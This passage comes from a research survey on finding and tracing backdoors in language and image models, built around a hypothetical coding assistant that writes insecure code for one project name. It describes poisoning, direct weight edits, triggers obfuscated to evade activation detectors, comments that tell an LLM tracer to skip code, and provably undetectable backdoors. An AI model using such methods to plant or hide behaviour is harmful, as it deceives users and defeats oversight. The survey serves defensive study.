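The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. In one of their backdoored models, the trigger was an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter in general scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and the group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.74 above it. Neither group contained the trigger, so an investigator could have discovered the trigger's subject without guessing the exact condition. However, the researchers deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, and a random collection of prompts might not contain any.

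Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The method is less useful for discovering a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because a meaningless string has no related subjects to test. This limitation matters less for Larkspur, since the reviewer already knows the name. The provider could compare D for matching requests about Larkspur and Foxglove.

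Making the backdoor harder to detect also made it less reliable. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the original's, the backdoor worked 13% to 48% of the time, down from 100%. They tried this on only one backdoor.

The reference model can be a relative of the suspect model rather than its exact ancestor, and for some models the researchers used one from the same family. This makes the method usable on more models, but the comparison then also picks up differences in how the two developers trained their models to handle sensitive requests. In a test of political censorship, prompts on subjects sensitive in China stood out clearly in Qwen2.5 but not in DeepSeek-7B. The researchers note that such a comparison cannot show whether anyone deliberately installed the behavior.

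Once an investigator has a working trigger, comparing activations can also help locate the mechanism behind it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* found its switch-like features by comparing clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. Suppressing one feature lowered the attack success rate by 96% in a model fine-tuned to misjudge the tone of a text, but by only 42% in a model whose weights had been edited directly to plant a backdoor for the same task.

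### When and where, but not why

A provider that saves copies of a model during training can find out when a flaw appeared. It would test the Larkspur requests on the saved copies until it found two consecutive ones, the earlier without the flaw and the later with it. If the flaw never disappears once it has appeared, the provider could find this pair among 64 copies in about six rounds of tests by halving the range each time. The cause is then likely to be in the data or edits that the provider added between those two copies.

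A version is a useful reference only if it lacks the behavior. If the public base model already contained the Larkspur flaw, subtracting one model from the other would remove the evidence along with everything else they share. The provider should therefore run the same requests on the reference before comparing weights.

Weight differences also show where the model changed, but the weights that moved most may not be the ones that produce the payload. In the experiments with "Quartz ledger:" and similar triggers, restoring the original values of all the weights the method had scanned left the attack success rate at 97%. The method also ranked the trigger first in a model that had lost its backdoor. To show that a part of the network causes the behavior, an investigator has to restore or suppress that part and see whether the payload stops.

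The number of changed weights can hint at how someone changed them. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a large share of the weights it is allowed to update, while the tampered Phi-2 differed in a few thousand. A difference that small suggests a direct edit, which does not happen by accident. But developers also edit weights for legitimate reasons, such as correcting a fact, and an attacker can obscure a direct edit by fine-tuning the model afterward.

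These comparisons don't show why the behavior is there, because poisoned and contaminated examples change the weights in the same way. For example, a comparison might show that the Larkspur flaw entered during the March fine-tune, but not who chose the data or whether they knew what was in it.

### Working without a reference

Without a reference model, an investigator cannot calculate the row-outlier score, because it measures a difference between two models. Some of the methods described earlier still work, including the search for memorized training text and, for backdoors that switch off refusals, the suppression ratio. But the search for memorized text can miss the trigger, and sometimes the payload too. When Tanveer drew 39 samples from the poisoned Llama model, 31 contained the payload but none contained the trigger. Samples from a model with directly edited weights contained neither.

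Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, replace the trusted model with a set of trusted inputs. Their method makes many small random changes to the suspect's weights and records how each change affects the loss on every trusted input. It does the same for a new input, using the model's own answer as the correct one. The score is the average correlation between the two:

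A(x) = average over trusted inputs t of corr[ℓ(t), ℓ(x)]

If the model handles the new input in its usual way, the same changes should disrupt its responses to both that input and a trusted request. Suppose four changes raise the loss on a trusted request by 1, 3, 2 and 4 units. If they raise the loss on a Foxglove request by 2, 6, 4 and 8, the correlation between the two sets of increases is 1. If they raise it on a Larkspur request by 5, 1, 1 and 5, the correlation with the trusted request is 0, which suggests that the model produces the Larkspur answer in a different way.

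The researchers tested the method on backdoored language models and compared it with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Type of backdoor | Functional attribution | Activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, "\|DEPLOYMENT\|", in Gemma 2 2B | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.544 to 0.972 |
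| The same trigger in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.987 to 0.992 | 0.455 to 0.976 |
| Contextual trigger, a biography of a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454 to 0.761 |
| Obfuscated, with training to make activations look normal | 1.000 | 0.365 to 0.910 |

The contextual result is especially useful because the model had to infer the user's job from a description rather than recognize a fixed phrase. But the method classifies individual inputs, not whole models, so someone must already have an input that contains the trigger. It also takes much more computation than the activation-based detectors.

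A low correlation does not mean that someone planted the behavior. In an image classifier, adversarial examples and pictures of a kind the model had never seen also stood out from ordinary inputs, but they formed separate clusters from the backdoored images, which might eventually help to distinguish causes. Keenan and colleagues reason that a hidden behavior must depend on weights the model hardly uses for ordinary answers, but that would be just as true of a behavior learned from contaminated data.

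### A scanner that suspected every clean model

The strongest warning about false alarms comes from a scanner that Tanveer built to work with or without a reference model. The scanner feeds the model rare tokens, special tokens that mark conversation structure, and other unusual vocabulary entries. It looks for odd outputs and for internal activity that differs from the activity on ordinary prompts. Then it places the suspicious tokens in realistic conversations and checks whether the model asks to run a program, download a file, or take a similar action.

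The scanner can label a model "backdoored" if it finds a request of that kind. It labels a model with weaker anomalies "suspicious" and a model with none "clean". Tanveer tested 22 models, mostly without a reference model. The scanner labeled four of the five tampered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labeled all 17 untampered models "suspicious".

The "suspicious" verdict therefore could not separate tampered models from clean ones. A major reason was that the scanner compared a model's response to rare and special tokens with its response to ordinary text, and clean models also respond differently to such tokens. In an earlier round, it flagged clean Gemma and Mistral models over rare tokens and a clean Llama model over special ones. Checking first for under-trained tokens, or giving the same tokens to a clean related model, could explain some of these anomalies.

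Ignoring unusual tokens would be unsafe because some of them were planted triggers. In one tampered Llama model, the scanner found six unusual tokens that each produced a request to open the computer's calculator. This payload, rather than the strangeness of the tokens, distinguished them from the harmless ones.

The rule labeled none of the 17 clean models "backdoored", but Tanveer had adjusted it while working with models from the same collection. An earlier version had raised false alarms over harmless material, including a tutorial on a common way of encoding data. Even if the 17 models had been new and independent, the result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 16%.

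The verdict also depends on whether the scanner recognizes the payload as an action. Tanveer planted a backdoor with a different kind of payload in GPT-2, and the scanner rated that model only as suspicious. A coding assistant that writes insecure database code for Larkspur would probably get the same rating, whether or not someone had planted the flaw.

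## Tracing misbehavior to training data

Comparing versions of a model might show that the Larkspur flaw entered during the March fine-tune, but not which training files caused it. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output. It requires the training data and usually the weights, so for most commercial models only the developer can do it.

### What would change without an example

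Attributing a flaw to a training file means determining whether the assistant would still write the flaw if that file had been left out of its training. The exact test is to remove the file, retrain the model and repeat the request. With 100,000 fine-tuning files, testing each one separately would take 100,000 training runs, and testing every possible group would take vastly more. Even a limited check takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses attribution to study how language models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining to check its results, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

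An influence function estimates the answer without retraining. If f is the output of interest, such as the probability of flawed code, then removing training example i changes it by about

Δf ≈ ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

where θ stands for the trained weights. The last term, ∇ℓᵢ, is the gradient of the loss on example i. It measures how hard the example is still pulling on each weight, and in which direction. H, the Hessian, describes how firmly all the examples together hold the weights in place, so multiplying by its inverse converts the loss of one example's pull into a movement of the weights. The first term, ∇f, translates that movement into a change in the output.

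Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and predicts that every file contains θ security holes. Its loss on a file with y holes is ½(θ − y)². After training on four files with 1, 1, 1 and 5 holes, it predicts the average, 2. The loss gradient for the file with 5 holes is 2 − 5 = −3. Each file adds 1 to H, so H is 4, and ∇f is 1 because the output is θ itself. The estimated effect of removing the file with 5 holes is 1 × ¼ × (−3) = −0.75, so the estimated new prediction is 1.25. Retraining on the other three files gives 1.

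The estimate is too small in magnitude because it uses the H of all four files, and three files constrain the weight less than four. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects this by calculating H without the example in question. Here that gives −3/3 = −1, the exact answer. On five datasets of images, text and sound, the corrected estimates closely matched the results of retraining, while ordinary influence functions typically underestimated them. These tests used simple classifiers, not whole neural networks.

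The formula is less accurate for neural networks because it assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, and neither is generally true of a large network. H also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a billion weights it would contain a billion billion numbers. Practical methods therefore approximate H. One of the most widely used, EK-FAC, treats the layers separately and replaces each layer's part of H with much smaller matrices.

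### Searching for groups

Influence functions work especially poorly on copies. In the simplified assistant described earlier, 250 flawed files and 10 sound ones that mention Larkspur lead to flawed code 96% of the time. Removing one flawed file lowers that by only about 0.015 percentage points, because the other 249 have the same effect. 250 such reductions add up to about 4 points, yet removing all 250 files would eliminate the flaw. The correction by Rubinstein and Hopkins would hardly help, because their proof that it is accurate for groups assumes that different examples affect the model in largely unrelated ways, which is not true of copies.

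*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks for groups of examples. Its program starts with the whole training set and one input that the model got wrong. For each training example, it calculates how the final layer's weights would start to change if the model were trained to unlearn that example by giving every label equal probability. It then sorts the examples into two clusters by these changes.

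Next, the program fine-tunes the model to forget one cluster while keeping its answers on everything else, and measures the loss on the wrong answer again. If the loss has not risen, the model still gives the wrong answer at least as much probability as before, so the program rules out that cluster as the cause and discards it. It then divides the remaining examples again and repeats until it can discard no more.

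In a classifier of small images with a yellow square as its planted trigger, the average loss on the wrong answer was 0.09 (a probability of about 91%). Forgetting an innocent cluster of training images lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), because poisoned images then made up more of the remaining data. Forgetting the poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91 (about 0.1%).

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malicious software, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. In every combination, at least 98.4% of the examples the program flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all poisoned examples. Ordinary influence functions scored below 69% on both measures for the small-image classifier. The influence-function run on ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures, had not finished after 15 days on four processors.

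The poisoned examples that the program missed seem to have had little effect. In a face-recognition model with eyeglasses as the trigger, leaving out the missed photographs reduced the attack success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equal number of poisoned photographs chosen at random.

The attacks were also hard to hide from the program. An attacker can try to make it less accurate by adding harmless images that fill the gap between the clean and poisoned clusters. With 10,000 such images, the share of blamed examples that were poisoned fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack then worked only 21% of the time.

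These results come from favorable conditions, because poisoned images made up 10% of the data in the main backdoor tests. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used were a far smaller share of the training data, and a method that repeatedly splits the data into two clusters might never separate such a small group.

### Examples the model has already learned

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives another reason why influence estimates miss poisoned data. Once a model fits an example well, its loss on that example is low and the gradient is close to zero. The estimate then assigns the example little influence, even if the model's answer depends on it. Backdoor examples are often easy to learn, so they are especially likely to be ranked too low.

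The problem also affects TracIn, which uses checkpoints saved during training instead of H. At each checkpoint, TracIn takes the dot product of a training example's gradient and the gradient of the output under investigation, then adds up the results. Suppose there is one checkpoint and the output's gradient has length 1. A poisoned example whose gradient points in exactly the same direction but has length 0.1 scores 0.1. An innocent example whose gradient is nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.1, but has length 10 scores 1 and therefore ranks above the poisoned example.

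Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length, so only its direction counts. The poisoned example then scores 1 and the clean one 0.1. To test the idea, they trained a classifier on 10,000 ordinary images, mainly to tell frogs from airplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros labeled as airplanes. When they looked for the training images that had caused the model to label another zero an airplane, existing methods consistently failed to rank the 150 zeros highly. Dividing by length improved a standard ranking score by up to 25 times. In attacks on image, speech and text models, their best version sometimes found every malicious example without flagging a clean one.

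They also use the distribution of scores to decide which outputs to investigate. An ordinary output usually depends strongly on few training examples and weakly on many, while an attacker's target depends strongly on unusually many. This could help a provider find affected requests that don't mention Larkspur, but contamination could produce the same pattern.

### Altering the affected input

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures how each training example's influence changes when a single misclassified image is altered. The method pairs the image with a random label and blurs, rotates or recolors it. This breaks the connection between the image and the poisoned data, so the influence of poisoned examples drops sharply, while the influence of clean examples shows no consistent trend. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags the training examples whose influence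 falls almost every time.

The team tested three attacks on each of two sets of 50,000 small images, with between 125 and 500 poisoned images in each test. After they retrained the models without the flagged images, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases, compared with three of the six for the next-best methods.

However, only 2% to 37% of the flagged images were actually poisoned, depending on the attack. In one test, the method found all 125 poisoned images but also flagged roughly 4,200 clean ones. This is acceptable for repairing a model, because losing some clean data does little harm to its accuracy, but it would be a poor basis for accusing whoever supplied the images. On a set of larger images, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose when the method used more affected inputs, from 49% with one to 67% with five.

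The results also show that a training example can be malicious without being responsible for the attack's success. In one attack on the 10-class dataset, the method flagged only 19.4% of the poisoned images, along with some clean ones, but removing all the flagged images stopped the attack completely. When the team removed only the other 80.6% of the poisoned images, the attack still worked every time.

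When searching for poisoned training examples, the misbehavior is a better starting point than a suspicious training file, because the poisoned examples all contribute to the misbehavior but may have little influence on one another. Li and colleagues tried starting from a known poisoned training image in the same attack, and the repair failed.

### Unbalanced data

If one kind of answer is much more common than others in the training data, harmless examples can appear to have caused a model's misbehavior. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in models that many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train together without sharing their data. If a participant has many cat pictures, its contributions push the model toward the answer "cat" for almost any input. When an attacker's trigger also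 produces "cat", that participant seems partly responsible.

Jia and colleagues score each participant twice, once for its influence on the wrong answer and once for its influence on the same label for an unrelated input, such as random noise. Suppose the wrong answer is "cat", and an attacker scores 8 and 1, while an honest participant with many cats in its data scores 8 and 9. Their first scores are the same, but their second scores differ because the honest participant favors "cat" in general, while the attacker favors it mainly for the triggered input.

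The same problem arises when one developer holds all the data. The team built an unbalanced set of 20,431 images, put a trigger in 10% of them, and made the trigger produce one of the more common labels.

| Method | Clean images blamed | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | 18.9% | 0% |
| Renormalized influence, with added clustering | 19.1% | 0% |
| Two scores, with random noise | 0.8% | 0.5% |
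| Two scores, with a real image | 0.2% | 0% |

Poison Forensics thus flagged roughly 3,500 clean images along with about 2,000 poisoned ones. Code is likely to be unbalanced too, because some ways of querying a database are much more common than others. The provider could compare each file's influence on the flawed Larkspur answer with its influence on the same flaw in an unrelated project. Computing these influence scores requires checkpoints that the provider saved during training, before anyone noticed the flaw.

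### From a flawed completion to its source files

The closest research to the Larkspur case is *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which traces insecure code suggestions to the training files that caused them. In the paper's scenario, an attacker puts poisoned files in public code repositories, a provider fine-tunes a model on them, and a user reports a bad suggestion. The provider still has the fine-tuning files but has not saved any gradients, so it cannot use most of the methods above.

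CodeTracer works in three stages. It first gives the user's prompt and the bad suggestion to a separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, which writes a "fingerprint" of the flaw. The fingerprint describes the type of vulnerability, its general form, why it is dangerous, and ways an attacker might disguise it. For example, code that loads a library under an innocent-looking name gets the same general form as code that loads it under its own name.

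CodeTracer then narrows the search. It splits each training file into functions and uses a second model to turn each function into a list of numbers that represents what the code does. A file's score is the similarity between the bad suggestion and the most similar function in the file:

score(file) = maxᵢ sim(suggestion, functionᵢ)

Taking the maximum prevents an attacker from hiding one bad function in a long, harmless file. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files. In the last stage, GPT-4.1 compares each one with the fingerprint to determine whether the file contains the same unsafe behavior.

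The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen, an open code model, on 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones (140 for an attack that needs several variants of each example). They tested eight attacks with three payloads: displaying web pages so that visitors can inject code, skipping the check that a website is genuine, and opening an internal service to outside networks. Before any tracing, the attacks succeeded between 17% and 89% of the time.

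CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any test, while Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89%. Gao and colleagues explain that poisoned code looks much like ordinary code and doesn't form a separate cluster. After they removed the poisoned files CodeTracer had traced, the attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time. Each trace took less than a minute and cost about $0.33. CodeTracer also remained accurate with 8 million clean files and the same small number of poisoned ones.

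CodeTracer still found nearly all of the poisoned files when the researchers tried to evade it directly. In one test they padded the bad functions with irrelevant code, and in another they surrounded the functions with comments telling the language model to skip that part. When the training data contained four attacks but only one had caused the reported suggestion, CodeTracer usually picked out the right files.

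False positives are a bigger problem than the reported rate suggests. CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files, which rounds to 0%. But in the tests with only 20 poisoned files, more than half of the files it flagged were clean.

CodeTracer also doesn't check whether a file affected the model. It looks for files that contain the same flaw, and many programmers write insecure code by accident. If the provider used it on the Larkspur flaw, it would probably find database code from many kinds of projects. The provider would then need to check how many of those files mention Larkspur. If the name appears in 80% of them but in only one in 10,000 files overall, the data clearly pair it with the flaw. If it appears in none of them, the files may have taught the model to write the flaw, but they don't explain why the name triggers it.

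### Attribution in large language models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used influence functions to rank training text by its estimated influence on language models with up to 52 billion weights, after filtering the text to find likely candidates. They found that a passage could lose nearly all its influence when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. A file that described the flaw before naming Larkspur might therefore have much less influence than one that gave the name first.

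In 2024, Chang and colleagues searched more than 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text without filtering it first. Their method was better than a simple text search at finding passages that affected the model's answer to a factual question, although the text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. An investigator who reads only the documents that mention the trigger and payload could therefore miss some of those that most affected the model's behavior. Libraries such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) are intended to make this kind of analysis more efficient for large language models.

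Confirming that the highest-ranked examples caused the output is harder. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed examples or changed their weight in training. The best evidence that removing traced examples stops an attack comes from image classifiers and fine-tuned code models, where retraining is practical. Influence rankings of a large language model's pretraining data are better used to choose documents for further testing than to identify the cause of an output.

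### Reading the traced data

Suppose the provider has traced the Larkspur flaw and listed the most influential files. The table shows what different patterns in that list would suggest. These predictions are based on how each cause works, and nobody has tested them on a large set of real cases.

| Pattern in the traced data | Most likely cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| A tight cluster that pairs the trigger with the payload | Data poisoning | Contamination from one widely copied source |
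| Scattered documents that look innocent | A shortcut learned from skewed data | An inductive backdoor, subliminal learning or disguised poison |
| Nothing relevant | A generalization failure, such as a glitch token | A direct edit to the weights, or a failed trace |

A tight cluster is the strongest sign of poisoning, but it can also arise by accident, as with the transcripts that affected Claude Opus 4. Differences within the cluster may be more informative than its size. Ordinary copying explains exact duplicates more easily than it explains hundreds of unrelated projects that contain the same error and differ only superficially.

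Scattered documents can hide an attack. With an inductive backdoor, they may never mention the trigger. An attacker could also alter documents already in the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* describes Infusion, a 2026 attack that uses influence functions to choose which existing examples to change. So far, Infusion has reliably changed the behavior of image models only, and its effects on language models are weaker.

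### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the most difficult case for attribution, because training data can pass on a trait that does not appear in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told the language model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward.

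Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code, had it generate numbers, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or extreme answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. The original model, before any of this training, never did, and models trained on numbers from a normal model did so less than 1% of the time.

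The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start from the same weights, training the second for one small step on the first's outputs moves it toward the first, whatever those outputs are about. The numbers therefore seem to carry a pattern specific to the weights of the model that generated them, which a model with a different base cannot pick up.

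CodeTracer would find nothing in such data, because no example contains the behavior. A gradient-based method might detect some influence, but it would be spread over thousands of similar lists of numbers. Investigators would do better to find out which model generated the data and whether that model has the same trait. They could also train a different base model on the same data. If the trait appears there too, the examples probably teach it through their content. If it appears only in models with the original base, subliminal learning is more likely.

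Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, so this could easily happen by accident. An earlier version of the coding assistant might have had the Larkspur flaw and passed it on through examples that contain no flawed code. This is speculative, because Cloud and colleagues mainly studied general preferences and attitudes, not a flaw tied to one name.

### Culprits without an attack

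Many tracing methods assume there was an attack, and they flag some of the training data as suspect even if there wasn't one. For example, an older method called activation clustering takes the training examples for each label and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort them into two clusters based on the model's internal activity. It then treats one cluster, usually the smaller, as possible poison. As *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) points out, k-means produces two clusters whether or not any poison is present.

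Li and colleagues tested this method on a set of 50,000 images, 500 of which were poisoned. In one attack, it found 99% of the poisoned images, but only 2.2% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it must have flagged about 22,500 images, nearly half of the dataset.

Influence rankings have a similar weakness, because some file always ranks first. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that bad code suggestions can have other causes, such as unbalanced data, but they study only the ones caused by backdoors. They also assume users report problems honestly. Someone could get a competitor's files blamed by reporting a made-up bad suggestion that resembles the competitor's code, so the researchers recommend that a person review each report.

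Jia and colleagues tested whether their method could recognize errors not caused by an attack. The method classifies an error as ordinary if every suspicious group of participants has about as much influence on an unrelated input as on the error. It correctly classified 96% of 50 errors caused by an attack and 98% of 50 ordinary ones. At those rates, if only 10 of 1,000 errors came from attacks, it would correctly attribute about 10 errors to attacks and wrongly attribute about 20 others to them. The ordinary errors weren't chosen to resemble a backdoor, so the results don't show how the method would handle contamination or a natural trigger.

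To avoid blaming the wrong files, the provider can also trace a sound answer. If the same files rank highest for both the assistant's secure Foxglove code and its flawed Larkspur code, they are probably just ordinary database examples. The provider can then repeat the March fine-tune twice, once without the files traced to Larkspur and once without an equal number of other database files chosen at random. If the flaw disappears only when the traced files are removed, they helped cause it. A provider can usually afford to repeat a fine-tune, but repeating a large model's initial training would cost far more, so a flaw that entered there may never be tested this way.

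## What can be proved about hidden backdoors

Retraining without the traced files can show what caused the Larkspur flaw, but not whether anyone planted it. Several theorems limit what even the best detector can do, and others guarantee that certain backdoors cannot stay hidden. Which theorems apply depends on what the attacker controlled and what the investigator has.

### A planted trigger can be an ordinary feature

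*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cat photographs in a training set show a cat in a hat, and no other animal in the set wears one. A classifier trained on this set may learn to treat a hat as a sign of a cat. The hats might be there because a photographer liked dressing up cats, or because an attacker edited them into ordinary photographs. If the editing was good enough, the files and labels could be identical in both cases. A program that examines only the data, or a model trained on them, would have to give the same result in both cases and would be wrong in one.

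Khaddaj and colleagues tried a rougher version of this attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the correct labels unchanged. Adding a hat to pictures of other things then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". Natural triggers work the same way. In models trained on the original ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture can produce the label "tennis ball".

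Every detector therefore relies on some assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Neural Cleanse depends on the planted trigger being small, but a trigger can be a large object, such as a hat. Activation clustering depends on poisoned examples producing distinctive internal activity, and attackers have designed poisoned examples that don't produce it.

### Looking for the strongest feature

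Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as the effect of adding one more example of it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The score g(k) measures how strongly the model favors the labeled answer on examples with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. If the score is 2.0 after training on 20 pictures of cats in hats and 2.3 after 21, the feature's strength at 20 is 0.3.

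Their detector works even when the feature is not known in advance. It trains many models on random parts of the data and estimates how much each training image raises or lowers the score of every other. Poisoned images share a trigger, so they strongly raise one another's scores. The detector searches for groups of images that raise one another's scores the most and flags the images that appear in these groups most often.

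The team tested eight attacks on a set of 50,000 small images and trained 100,000 models for each attack. Before the defense, the classifiers correctly labeled 11% to 76% of images with the trigger. After the team removed the most suspicious tenth of the data (a fifth in one case) and retrained, the classifiers labeled 83% to 85% correctly. An earlier method that needs much less computation did slightly better on six attacks but worse on the other two, with only 71% correct on one.

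The assumption failed at first for an attack with 2,500 poisoned images. A random half of the data already contained enough of them to teach the trigger fully, so adding another made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples solved the problem.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature on the grounds that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defense to single out the planted one. This reasoning is sensible for repairing a model, but in a sabotage investigation the detector may flag innocent photographs, such as ones of cats in hats.

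### No detector works against every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a related limit for detectors that have no information about the type of attack. They assumed that the detector has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean examples, which is more than any real investigator has. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing.

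For example, suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a vast number of possible images, and the attacker takes poisoned ones from a secret, randomly chosen 1% of them. The two sources are very different, but a few thousand poisoned images look just like a few thousand clean ones. The difference begins to show only when some images appear more than once.

When the number of possible examples is finite, universal detection requires a training set that grows roughly with the square root of that number. A 28-by-28-pixel grayscale image with 256 shades per pixel has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. By Pichler and colleagues' formula, a detector with a 10% error rate against every attack that overlaps clean data by at most 1% would need more than 10⁹⁰⁰ training images.

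Real photographs are not spread evenly over all possible pictures, and real attackers don't choose the worst possible attack for each detector. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific settings. Their result means that a detector's success depends on its designers' assumptions about the attacker, stated or unstated.

### Undetectability as a guessing game

Cryptographers have studied whether an attacker can make a tampered model look like the product of honest training. They describe this as a game. A referee flips a coin and gives a tester either an honestly trained model or a tampered one, and the tester guesses which it is. The tester's advantage is

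|P("tampered" when tampered) − P("tampered" when honest)|

where P is the probability that the tester gives that answer. A tester who answers "tampered" for 53% of tampered models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.03 and wins 51.5% of the games.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no tester with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage. It is statistically undetectable if the advantage stays close to zero even with unlimited computing time. The tester may have black-box or white-box access.

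Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that no computationally feasible test can detect with black-box access, meaning by querying the model without seeing its internals. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography also depends on their existence.

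The proof relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one. The tampered model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. Reading the weights doesn't make forgery easier, but it may reveal that the model contains a signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide.

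Their white-box result is stronger but covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and data, changing only the random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. For one kind of network, detecting the pattern would mean solving hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. For the other kind, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network of points.

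A customer could therefore verify the data and every step of the computation and still miss the backdoor, unless they also verified where the random numbers came from. Nobody has proved a comparable result for the networks in common use. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) only conjecture that their backdoors in modern image classifiers are undetectable, and they argue that trained networks already contain internal directions that an attacker could exploit.

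### Almost no trace in the weights

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some backdoors in deep networks are statistically undetectable even with white-box access. Their theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random weights that training never changes, and it compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
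- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither greatly magnify small differences nor erase large ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

A typical language model doesn't qualify, because training changes its first layer.

The backdoor lets its owner find collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with almost the same output. In a system that compares images, a collision could produce a false match. A random first layer of this kind almost always has patterns that someone could add to any input while barely changing the output. Finding such a pattern from the weights is infeasible under standard assumptions about lattices. But an attacker can choose a pattern first and then generate random weights to fit it. The number of patterns varies so little from one random layer to another that these weights have almost the same distribution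 as weights generated without a backdoor.

The squares of the weights still add up to slightly less, on average, in a tampered layer. If n is 1,000,000 and m is 100, the average total is about 100 lower out of 100 million, while the total normally varies by about 14,000 from one layer to the next. A tester who relied on this difference would win about 50.14% of the games. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that no test can do much better, because any test's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring a constant and a slowly growing factor.

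The guarantee is weaker when the first layer compresses less. In the team's demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. For that network √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem gives little assurance that a tester would miss the backdoor.

An untampered network of this kind also has collisions, but nobody knows where they are. Almost the only difference in the tampered network is that someone knows one of the secret patterns, and examining the weights cannot show whether anyone does.

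### Backdoors taught through labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves a result that favors defenders. The result assumes that the attacker can convey the rule for which inputs are triggers to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the rule is "the request mentions Larkspur", the labels are flawed code for requests that mention Larkspur and sound code for the rest.

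If an attacker installs a backdoor by training a model on labeled examples, the trained model can tell new triggers from other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule that separates them. An investigator with the same number of labeled examples, drawn from the same kinds of input, could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

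Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Given 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%.

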